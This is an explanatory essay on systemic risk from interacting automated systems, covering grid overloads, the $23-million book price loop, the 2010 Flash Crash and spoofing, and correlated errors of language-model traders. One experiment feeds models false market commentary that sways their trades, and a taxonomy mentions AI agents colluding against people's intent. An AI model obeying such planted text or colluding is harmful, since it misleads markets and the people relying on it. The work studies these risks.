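# How Automated Decision Systems Interact, and Why Their Combined Risk Is Hard to Assess

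## When is the risk of several automated systems more than the sum of their separate risks?

An automated decision system is software that takes or strongly shapes a decision without a person deciding each case. Some systems apply rules that a programmer wrote, and others apply a model that learned from data. For example, from 2017 many petrol stations in Germany adopted programs that adjust the pump price using past prices, the weather and information about competitors (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Employers use screening programs that rank or reject job applications before a recruiter reads them. Some electricity retailers schedule the charging of customers' electric cars based on the wholesale price. Examples include Intelligent Octopus Go in Britain and Jedlix in the Netherlands and France (Hirth, *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, 2026).

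Developers normally test an automated decision system by itself. A system is well-behaved, as the term is used here, if it meets its specification and passes its own tests. The specification may still be unwise, and the tests may leave out other companies' systems that act on the same market, cable or person. Several well-behaved systems can together do harm that none of them would do alone.

### The interaction effect

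Suppose that two systems, A and B, can run separately or together, and that someone can measure the harm in each case. The interaction effect is the part of the joint outcome that is not the sum of what each system causes when it runs without the other:

interaction effect = harm(both) − harm(A alone) − harm(B alone) + harm(neither)

The last term corrects for harm that may occur with neither system running. Both "alone" figures include this background harm, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the last term adds it back once. A result of zero means the harms simply add up. A positive result means the two systems do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, and a negative result means they do less.

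For example, two companies might charge electric cars through a power line that can carry 10 megawatts (MW). Each company's controller shifts 6 MW of charging to the cheapest hour of the night. If harm is measured as the number of megawatts above the line's limit, either controller alone causes none. Together they put 12 MW on the line, which is 2 MW too much. The interaction effect is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 MW, so all of the harm comes from the interaction. Neither controller's program contains a mistake, and neither company would find the problem by testing its own controller alone.

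That calculation assumes that nobody else uses the line. Other customers' demand changes the result, and not in one direction:

| Other demand (MW) | Overload with neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

With 4 MW of other demand, each controller alone fills the line exactly to its limit and passes its test, but the two together overload it by 6 MW. With 10 MW of other demand, the line has no room left, so each controller alone causes the full 6 MW of overload and the joint harm is just the sum. The worst total harm therefore occurs in the row with no interaction, but either company would have found that harm by testing alone. The upper rows are the dangerous ones from a tester's point of view, because there the two systems use up a margin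 that each operates as if it had to itself.

Anyone using the formula has to state how they measure harm. If damage to the line grows with the square of the overload, the last row gives 144 − 36 − 36 + 0 = 72 instead of zero. They also have to state what "B is off" means, because B's customers still have to drive in the morning and will charge their cars at some hour.

Testing the systems in pairs does not always reveal their combined risk. If three controllers each draw 4 MW from the empty 10 MW line, every pair passes the test at 8 MW, but all three together exceed the line's capacity at 12 MW.

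### Charging on real grids

Something close to the toy case happens in Denmark. In *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs*, Brylle, Andersen and Madsen (2026) examined consumption at a substation in a residential area with many electric cars. Charging closely followed low wholesale prices, and the load rose each day to as much as 50% above the transformer's rated limit. Of the overloaded hours, 76% fell between midnight and six in the morning, when electricity was cheapest. The old evening peak, when network tariffs are still highest, caused almost no overloading. This is only one substation, and we can't tell from its total load how much of the charging a program scheduled and how much the owners timed themselves.

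Hirth reviewed 44 studies of electric cars that charge when power is cheap and found that nearly all of them report a new peak in demand, often at least twice the old one. But 34 of the 38 simulations held the wholesale price fixed however many cars responded to it. In reality, when millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, the price in that hour rises and some of the charging moves to other hours. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car that follows prices. With fixed prices, the peak rose by 260%, after an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars use. When charging could raise the price, the peak rose by 5%.

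So the same shared price can gather the cars into a single hour and then spread them out again. The spreading depends on retailers correctly anticipating how their customers' cars will respond. Hirth's model assumes that they do, but Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. The spreading also depends on where the cars are. The price is national, so a neighbourhood with far more electric cars than average is too small to move it, and in the simulations the peaks returned where cars were locally concentrated. The Danish substation, with its many electric cars, looks like such a case, which is why the measurement and the simulation do not contradict each other.

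Interaction can also reduce harm. Suppose a battery operator sends 12 MW out over the 10 MW line in an hour when power is expensive. Alone, the battery overloads the line by 2 MW. If a controller charges cars behind the same line with 6 MW in that hour, the flow halves and the overload disappears. The interaction effect is 0 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −2 MW. Similarly, in Hirth's simulation, cars that can feed power back to the grid raised the peak flow out of the neighbourhood by 115% under fixed prices but lowered it by 6% under responsive prices, which suggests that such cars can help to absorb local solar power. Such cases are worth keeping in mind because most of the literature on interacting systems is about harm. Hammond and colleagues say that they almost entirely neglect the benefits, including greater robustness.

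### How systems meet

Two systems can interact only if something connects them. The connection may take several forms:

- They act on a shared environment, such as a price, a road or a power line. The charging controllers exchange no messages, and neither company need know that the other exists.
- They contain a shared component, such as the same language model, data source or supplier. A flaw in the component then shows up in both at once.
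- They decide about the same person. An employer, a landlord and a lender may each run a screening program, and one applicant bears all three results.
- One system's output becomes another's input, as when one program writes a summary and the next acts on it.
- They send each other messages directly, as two purchasing programs do when they bargain.

Connecting systems does not by itself produce an interaction effect. In an experiment with 100 news articles, Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles, and checked how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This serious loss averages four or five percentage points per rewrite. If a single rewrite on its own causes about that much loss, the total is just the sum of the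 separate losses.

The shared environment is the hardest of these connections to notice, because a log of messages between the systems would be empty. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls this indirect interaction: one system changes the environment and another reacts to the change, much as ants follow a scent trail.

### Where the idea comes from

Telephone engineers encountered this problem long before AI became a concern. In the standard example, which *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) retells, one team builds call forwarding and another builds call waiting. Each feature works on its own, but the two conflict when a call arrives on a busy line, because each would handle the call differently. Software engineers call this a feature interaction.

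In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul noted that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from their components, and warned that larger and more connected software would produce more unwanted behaviour of this kind. His examples, which Gomez and other members of a Brown University seminar discussed in *11/3 Reviews* (2009), included London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed under pedestrians, and faults in computer networks. Mogul offered no experiments, but proposed a research programme to classify the misbehaviour and its usual causes, then learn to detect, diagnose, predict and mitigate it.

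Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe three ways that advanced AI agents (systems that pursue goals with some autonomy) can fail when they interact. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

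A small experiment on driving illustrates miscoordination. One copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on the American convention of pulling to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training. Each trained copy followed the convention it had learned. Because the experimenters chose conventions that clashed, the result shows how miscoordination can arise but not how often it occurs on roads.

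"Conflict" has a broad meaning in this scheme. It would cover the two charging companies if the line tripped and left both sets of cars uncharged, even though neither company was working against the other.

Behind the three modes Hammond and colleagues place seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of them:

- information asymmetries, where one agent holds facts that another lacks;
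- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes how the whole group behaves;
- selection pressures, where training or users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another enter runaway loops or become unpredictable;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats;
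- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security, which covers attacks that need several agents or that spread from one to the next.

They call the list neither exhaustive nor free of overlap. A dispute may start from missing information and then escalate through a runaway loop.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) argues that simple programs need the same attention as advanced agents. It defines an algorithmic collision as an interaction between systems whose developers or owners don't know what else is operating around them. Its examples include two booksellers' pricing rules that drove the price of a textbook above 23 million dollars, and a hypothetical night on which every electricity company switches on its customers' appliances at the same moment because power is cheap. Another example began with a broken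 component. The trading firm Knight Capital lost 460 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012 because a technician had forgotten to copy code to a server, though other programs then made the problem worse.

Chiodo and Müller also point out how quickly the number of possible interactions grows. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190 pairs, and doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. They conclude that registers and licences could remove many blind spots even if they covered only some of the systems. The formula overstates the problem when most pairs never interact, but understates it when a group can cause harm that no pair in it could, as with the three 4 MW controllers.

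In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute in Berlin examined society-wide harm. They compiled a list of risks from earlier studies and two hypothetical scenarios, an electricity grid run by AI agents and a welfare system in which agents eventually score citizens. Such scenarios can reveal a path to harm that nobody had considered, but not how likely it is. According to the study, feedback tends to be stable in a system with both reinforcing and restraining influences, and unstable in a system with only one kind. Hirth's price response is a restraining influence, and the simulations with fixed prices leave it out.

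### Systemic risk and emergent behaviour

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole market, network or public service is impaired, rather than that one component fails. The term comes from finance, where it referred to the collapse of an entire financial system. Darius and colleagues extend it to serious damage to social values, assets or goods, including slow damage such as growing polarisation on social media. An interaction effect can be too local to be systemic, as when 2 MW too much on one line leaves a neighbourhood without power for an evening. A systemic failure can also happen without any interaction effect, since one faulty program at a large enough operator could bring down a network by itself.

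Researchers disagree more about the word "emergent". Darius and colleagues use it for behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of its components. *Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of research on large systems made up of other systems, allows that emergent behaviour can be surprising and still deducible. Hammond and colleagues exclude mere accumulation and reserve their section on emergence for the goals and abilities of the group, though they grant that all the risks they study are emergent in some sense. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) applies the word to every risk that arises from interaction among agents. Chiodo and Müller write of "unpredictable emergent interactions", but in a footnote to that phrase they distinguish their subject from emergence, which they illustrate with a flock of starlings moving as one.

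Some doubt that the word "emergent" is needed. In a 2013 talk, the computer scientist John Rushby asked whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected. His answer in *Emergent Misbehavior* was "probably the latter", though he thought it might still be useful to treat them as a separate kind of failure. Gomez objected to Mogul that the designer of a piece of software generally has a view of the whole, so a failure to foresee its behaviour is no different from an ordinary bug. This objection is fair for a program with one designer, but it is much weaker for the two charging companies because nobody designed their combined system.

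Under the strict definition, the overload in the charging case would not count as emergent, because anyone who knows both controllers and the limit of the line can deduce it by adding 6 and 6. Whether a harm is emergent would then depend on what the person assessing it knows. A looser definition avoids this problem by defining emergent behaviour as a pattern of the whole that arises from the interaction of its parts and appears in none of them alone. The overload meets this definition, and so do many harmless or useful patterns.

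A claim that now appears often in writing on AI safety needs the same care. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that nobody can predict the dynamics of a group of agents from safety tests on single agents. This is true if the tests are the only evidence, because they contain no information about the other agents or what connects them. Someone who also has that information may be able to predict how the group will behave. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that a collective of safe agents is not safe by default.

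There is less direct evidence for such statements than their confidence suggests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers that addressed the theme, fewer than for any other. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, concedes that none of the experiments it cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Probably no experiment could establish perfect alignment, but an investigator can check whether a system meets its specification and passes its own tests, and the two charging controllers do both.

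## How can two sensible rules drive each other to an absurd result?

The two car-charging controllers cause damage in a single step, when both put their load on the line in the same hour. Other systems respond to each other repeatedly. In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the conditions that it, or another system, responds to next. If each pass through the loop enlarges the effect a little, two modest rules can produce a result that neither owner intended.

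### The 23-million-dollar book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he repeatedly reloaded the page and worked out the sellers' rules from their prices. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

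Each rule makes some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, so some buyers might pay extra for a seller they trusted. If one did, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and resell it, so its price had to cover that cost and leave a profit.

Anyone can check the two multipliers by starting from the first price that Eisen saw and applying the rules in turn:

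| Seller that changes its price | Calculated price | What Eisen recorded |
|---|---|---|
| (starting point: profnath) | – | $1,730,045.91 |
| bordeebook | $2,198,177 | about $400,000 above profnath |
| profnath | $2,194,440 | – |
| bordeebook | $2,788,232 | nearly $2.8 million |
| profnath | $2,783,492 | nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of bordeebook |
| bordeebook | $3,536,674 | $3,536,675.57 |
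| bordeebook, eight days later | $23,698,690 | $23,698,655.93 |

The calculation misses the final price by $34, which rounding in the multipliers can explain. Chiodo and Müller give profnath's multiplier as 0.9963, but this must be a misprint. That multiplier would have left the two prices more than $10,000 apart when Eisen saw them within $5,000 of each other.

### Loop gain

The loop gain is the factor by which a small disturbance is multiplied on one trip around a feedback loop. Here it is the product of the two multipliers:

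0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price grows exponentially whenever the product is above 1. After *n* days, it is 1.268ⁿ times what it was at the start, so it doubles about every three days (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.268 ≈ 2.9). It would take 51 days to climb from an ordinary price of $135 to the peak.

Neither rule alone makes prices keep rising. If a competitor held its price at $100, profnath's program would set $99.83 and bordeebook's would set $127.06, and neither would change its price again. A tester who tried either program against a fixed price would therefore have approved the program.

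The end of the episode was close to such a test. On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23. According to Chiodo and Müller, the seller had noticed the problem, corrected the price and switched off its program. The other program kept running and set bordeebook's price at $134.97, an unremarkable markup, using the same rule that had produced a price of $23.7 million the day before.

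Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. An upper limit in either one would have stopped the climb, so both specifications can fairly be called unwise. But the missing limit did no harm until the two programs interacted.

### When does a loop settle?

If the gains around a loop multiply to less than one, a disturbance shrinks with each trip, and the loop settles. Control engineers call this the small-gain condition.

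Suppose profnath had instead charged $20 plus half of bordeebook's price. The loop gain would have been 0.5 × 1.270589, or about 0.64, and the two prices would have settled near $55 and $70. If a clerk had then raised profnath's price by $10 by mistake, the excess would have shrunk to $6.35 after one day and $4.04 after two, and fallen below a dollar within six. Bordeebook's rule is the same in both cases, so whether it is safe depends on the other seller's rule, which bordeebook may know nothing about.

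A loop can also settle at a bad value. If two sellers each charge 0.9983 times the other's price, the loop gain is 0.9966. Their prices would fall towards zero, halving about every seven months, unless one of them set a minimum.

The formal small-gain condition defines each system's gain as the most that the system can ever amplify a signal. A loop that meets the condition always settles, but one that fails it may still settle if its responses counteract a disturbance instead of adding to it. Many useful control systems work this way, although delay can make them unstable.

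Suppose a program tries to keep the load on a large power line at a target. Every minute it measures how far the load is from the target and moves it back by 80% of the difference. With up-to-date measurements, an excess of 10 MW shrinks to 2 MW after one minute and 0.4 MW after two. If the measurements arrive two minutes late, the program keeps cutting the load after the excess is gone. After three minutes the load is 14 MW below the target, and after eight it is 21.5 MW above. The swings keep growing, even though the program applies the same rule throughout.

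The gain determines how much a disturbance grows on each trip around the loop, but its growth in an hour also depends on how many trips the programs complete. The booksellers' programs completed one trip a day, so people had weeks to notice the problem. If both programs had changed their prices every minute, the climb from $135 to $23.7 million would have taken 51 minutes.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

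Programs on financial markets respond far faster than that. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down 1,010.14 points for the day, or about 9%, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME Group runs the Chicago exchange where the crash began.

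*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, written by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in their study *The Flash Crash* (2017). The official account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000.

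The market was already weak before the steepest part of the fall. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Slides from a joint meeting of the SEC and CFTC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 4.35% for the day at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is normally a way to avoid disturbing a market, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

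The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and hold little at any moment, as well as other intermediaries and investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon began to sell as well, and passed contracts rapidly among themselves. Kyle, who co-wrote *The Flash Crash*, calls this the "hot potato" effect in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Trading volume rose sharply, and because the fund's program sold in proportion to volume, it sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published just after the official report, attributed the crash to this loop.

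The strength of the loop depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to 5 contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then adds 0.45 of a contract (9% of 5) to its next round of selling, so each round is smaller than the last and the loop dies out. If each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading (1 ÷ 0.09), each round is larger than the last. The real number must have varied from minute to minute, but a rule that is harmless on a calm day can set off larger and larger sales when the same contracts keep changing hands.

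Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. The price of the E-mini fell 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015). By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

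At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, prices stabilised, and the E-mini began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single case cannot show what would have happened without it.

By 3:08 p.m., the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price. Many individual shares and funds fared worse in between, partly because stop-loss orders created a second feedback loop. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once a price falls to a chosen level, so a falling price triggers sales that push it down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders and ordinary investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

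### The dispute over causes

In the official account, the crash starts with the fund's sale, but the sale is not the only cause. Chilton read the account as showing that "there was no one culprit". According to Kyle's slides, the fund sold unusually quickly compared with other sales of similar size, and earlier price falls had used up many of the waiting buy orders. The crash therefore depended on the sale's speed and the state of the market as well as its size.

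Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the account on each side. They looked for accounts that traded throughout the day while holding few contracts, classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders, and called the rest market makers. They compared how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, during the crash and on the three days before it.

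As prices fell, the market makers' trading pattern changed significantly, but the high-frequency traders' did not. Neither group could have absorbed the fund's order to sell 75,000 contracts, because the high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 and the market makers never more than 1,500. Kyle concludes that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small either to cause the crash or to prevent it. These traders softened the fall at first by buying. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and prices dropped sharply at the same time.

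The same trading pattern can have a different effect when market conditions change. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that on 6 May prices seemed to move further after the high-frequency traders sold, and to stay down for longer, than on the previous days. With so few buy orders left, the same sale had more impact. The feedback loop's gain had risen because the market around the programs had changed, while the programs themselves appear to have carried on as usual. A test on any of the three earlier days would therefore not have shown the higher gain.

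The study's findings warrant some caution. The main result is a failure to find a difference during a fall that lasted less than 14 minutes, and the co-authors draw no causal conclusions from the way holdings and prices moved together. The study is also not independent of the official account, because all four co-authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report relied in part on an early version of their analysis.

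Others disagreed with parts of that account. The market data company Nanex, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, its program waited for buyers and did not push the price down directly. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the fund's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. They also suggested that the arbitrage that normally keeps the E-mini in line with a large fund tracking the same index may have broken down.

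### The spoofing case

A new suspect in the crash appeared five years later, in April 2015, when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-mini market. Sarao had used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders at once, a few price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to buy from them. On a sample of days the CFTC examined, Sarao cancelled more than 99% of these orders without a trade. Placing orders while intending to cancel them is called spoofing.

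The method works because other traders, and many of their programs, treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price will fall. Eisen and his friends had wondered how to exploit booksellers whose prices they could predict to the fifth digit, and Sarao found a way to profit from predictable responses in a much larger market. According to the CFTC's complaint, the false orders temporarily lowered the price, which typically rebounded when Sarao switched the program off, and he traded on the swings.

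On 6 May 2010, the program ran continuously for more than two hours just before the plunge and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market. In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC (2016) announced that, in a proposed settlement of its own case, he also admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

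The admission establishes that Sarao manipulated the market, but not how much this contributed to the crash. The CFTC says only that he contributed to an order imbalance, which contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. Chiodo and Müller go further, writing that spoofing partly triggered it. The CFTC also says that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015, and the only Flash Crash on those days was on 6 May, so his false orders cannot have been enough to cause it by themselves. They may still have mattered on a day when buyers were scarce and a very large sale was under way.

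The explanations are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. The fund supplied real selling pressure, the high-frequency traders added volume and later competed for the same buyers, and Sarao made the market look more one-sided than it was. It is still unclear how much each contributed. Applying the interaction formula would require knowing how that afternoon would have gone without the fund's program, without Sarao's, and without either, and nobody could observe those alternatives.

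### Why Knight Capital is a different case

Writers, including Chiodo and Müller, often mention the Flash Crash together with Knight Capital's trading loss of 2012, but Chiodo and Müller note that Knight's trouble began among a few programs inside a single company. One server was missing code, so the system stopped recording completed orders as complete and kept resending them. The episode wiped out 75% of Knight's share value, and another firm acquired the company later that year.

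This was a kind of feedback failure, because the signal that should have stopped each order never arrived. But it did not need a second company's program to trigger it, and on this description the error repeated without having to grow each time. Knight's system was also not doing what Knight had specified. Knight could have found the fault by sending the server one test order and checking whether it stopped after the order was filled. The same check on the mutual fund's program in 2010 would have found nothing wrong.

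## What happens when many systems think alike?

In the Flash Crash, programs responded to one another's sales. Systems can also cause damage together without responding to each other, by doing the same thing at the same time. The car-charging controllers do this when each picks the cheapest hour of the night.

Correlated behaviour is the tendency of separate systems to act, or to err, in the same direction at the same time. One common cause is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, data, supplier or rule. Either can occur without the other. Traders with entirely different programs may all sell on the same bad news, and copies of a single language model sometimes disagree.

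A monoculture can arise even when every decision-maker chooses sensibly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that society can end up worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is the better choice for each decision-maker individually. When the decision-makers are employers or lenders, a shared error can also lead all of them to reject the same person.

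### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose N programs each estimate the value of a share, and the market price reflects the average of their estimates. Each program's error has variance σ², which measures how widely its errors spread around zero. Let ρ be the average correlation between two programs' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² each. There are N(N − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice, and they average ρσ²:

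variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more programs join. The second, which Ross and colleagues call a floor, does not contain N, so adding programs cannot reduce it.

With N = 50, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.7/50 + 0.3 = 0.314, compared with 1/50 = 0.02 if the errors were independent. Averaging 50 correlated programs therefore reduces the variance about as much as averaging three independent ones (1 ÷ 0.314 ≈ 3.2), and averaging a million correlated ones would do hardly any better (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3).

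The difference is much greater for large errors. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve. The chance that the average estimate is too high by at least 1, which is one standard deviation for a single program, is less than one in a trillion if the errors are independent, but about 1 in 27 if ρ = 0.3.

This is an interaction effect in the sense defined earlier. If harm is the expected square of the total error, each of two programs causes harm of σ² when it runs alone, and together they cause harm of 2σ² + 2ρσ². The interaction effect is 2ρσ², which is zero when the errors are uncorrelated and negative when they tend to offset each other.

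### Two cases on the power grid

When systems follow the same fixed rule, the correlation between their actions can be close to 1. European power grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), which rises when supply exceeds demand. From the mid-2000s, German technical rules required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This is sensible for a single rooftop, since disconnecting it removes a little of the surplus. But by the early 2010s, the installations under this rule could produce several times the 3,000 MW that the continental European grid keeps in reserve for a sudden loss of supply. On a sunny day, a modest surplus could have made them all disconnect at once, causing a shortage too large for the reserve to cover.

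Frequencies that high occurred in November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose above 51 Hz. This happened after ten at night, when solar panels were producing no power.

In 2012, the German government ordered grid operators to refit about 315,000 solar installations that were set to switch off at the same grid frequency, 50.2 Hz. If each installation instead had a 1% chance of switching off in a given minute, independently of the others, about 3,150 would switch off, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than 150. With the shared threshold, either none switches off or all do. The newer rules make solar installations reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, by 40% per hertz, so at 50.3 Hz the grid loses 4% of their output instead of all of it.

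On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, a region with many data centres. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW then switched to their own backup power at almost the same time, removing that demand from the grid.

In a January 2025 incident review, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, traced the loss to the customers' own equipment. A common protection scheme counts voltage dips, and after three within a minute it moves the data centre to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The equipment at each centre protected the computers as intended. The grid stayed up, but its frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down.

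In both cases, nobody could have detected the danger from records of ordinary days. No inverter disconnects while the frequency stays below 50.2 Hz, so those records contain no disconnections from which to estimate a correlation. An engineer could have found the danger only by comparing the settings.

### Language models in a simulated market

Although settings can be compared line by line, nobody can tell how a language model will respond to a piece of news just by inspecting it. Ross and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore tested seven language models on the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers.

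They then split each model's trades into two parts. The corrective part is what a straight-line fit to the price gap can explain, such as buying when the price is $100 and the fair value is $120. The rest is the non-corrective part, which can include sensible responses to the price trend as well as mistakes. If many traders share it, it does not cancel out.

Across the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, the non-corrective parts were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher average capability. This held whether the researchers measured capability by a knowledge and reasoning test (MMLU-Pro) or by users' votes in the Chatbot Arena. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs using the test and 48% using the votes. Sharing a company made no statistically significant difference. The estimated floor was 0.010, about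 half the variance of a single model (0.021). This implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5, at which averaging even a very large number of models reduces error only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

The second experiment simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Each run mixed copies of one language model with "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as the researchers replaced more noise traders with language models. When all the traders were language models, the average distance between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ranking follows how much each model traded for a given gap between price and true value.

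In a third experiment, every language model also received eight pieces of false market commentary in each round. All eight said that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the model to trade on a lower estimate. The average distance between price and true value now grew with the share of language models, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. All of the language models' orders pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was mixed and generic, but with the false commentary only 68% of the Gemini model's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

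### Do better models make riskier markets?

Ross and colleagues conclude that more capable models can pose a greater systemic risk because they behave more alike. Their experiments support some steps in this argument better than they support the argument as a whole.

The statistical evidence for the link with capability is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values match a calculation that treats the 21 pairs as independent observations, but the pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift all six. A fairer test would repeatedly shuffle the capability scores among the seven models and count how often the shuffled scores produce a link at least as strong as the reported one.

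The panel had seven models, but an appendix lists eight. One of the eight, the small Llama 3.2 3B, scores far below the rest in the Chatbot Arena. If it was in the panel, the six pairs that include it may account for much of the trend. The appendix lists two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs in which both models come from the same company. Ross and colleagues infer that buying from more suppliers would not address the main problem, but three pairs are too few to show that the supplier is unimportant.

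The correlation can also rise without raising the floor. If the shared part of the models' errors has a variance of 0.3 and the individual part has a variance of 0.7, the correlation is 0.3. If better models reduce the individual part to 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.5, but the floor stays at 0.3 and the total error falls. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the floor rises only if the correlation grows faster than the variance shrinks, but they report one floor for the whole panel and do not show that it rises with capability.

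The market simulations do not fill this gap, because every run used copies of a single model. Without a market of dissimilar models for comparison, the experiments cannot show how much damage the similarity did. The second experiment also used only five random seeds per condition, and the third used only three. A seed fixes the chance events of a run, so a few seeds give little idea of how much the results vary by chance.

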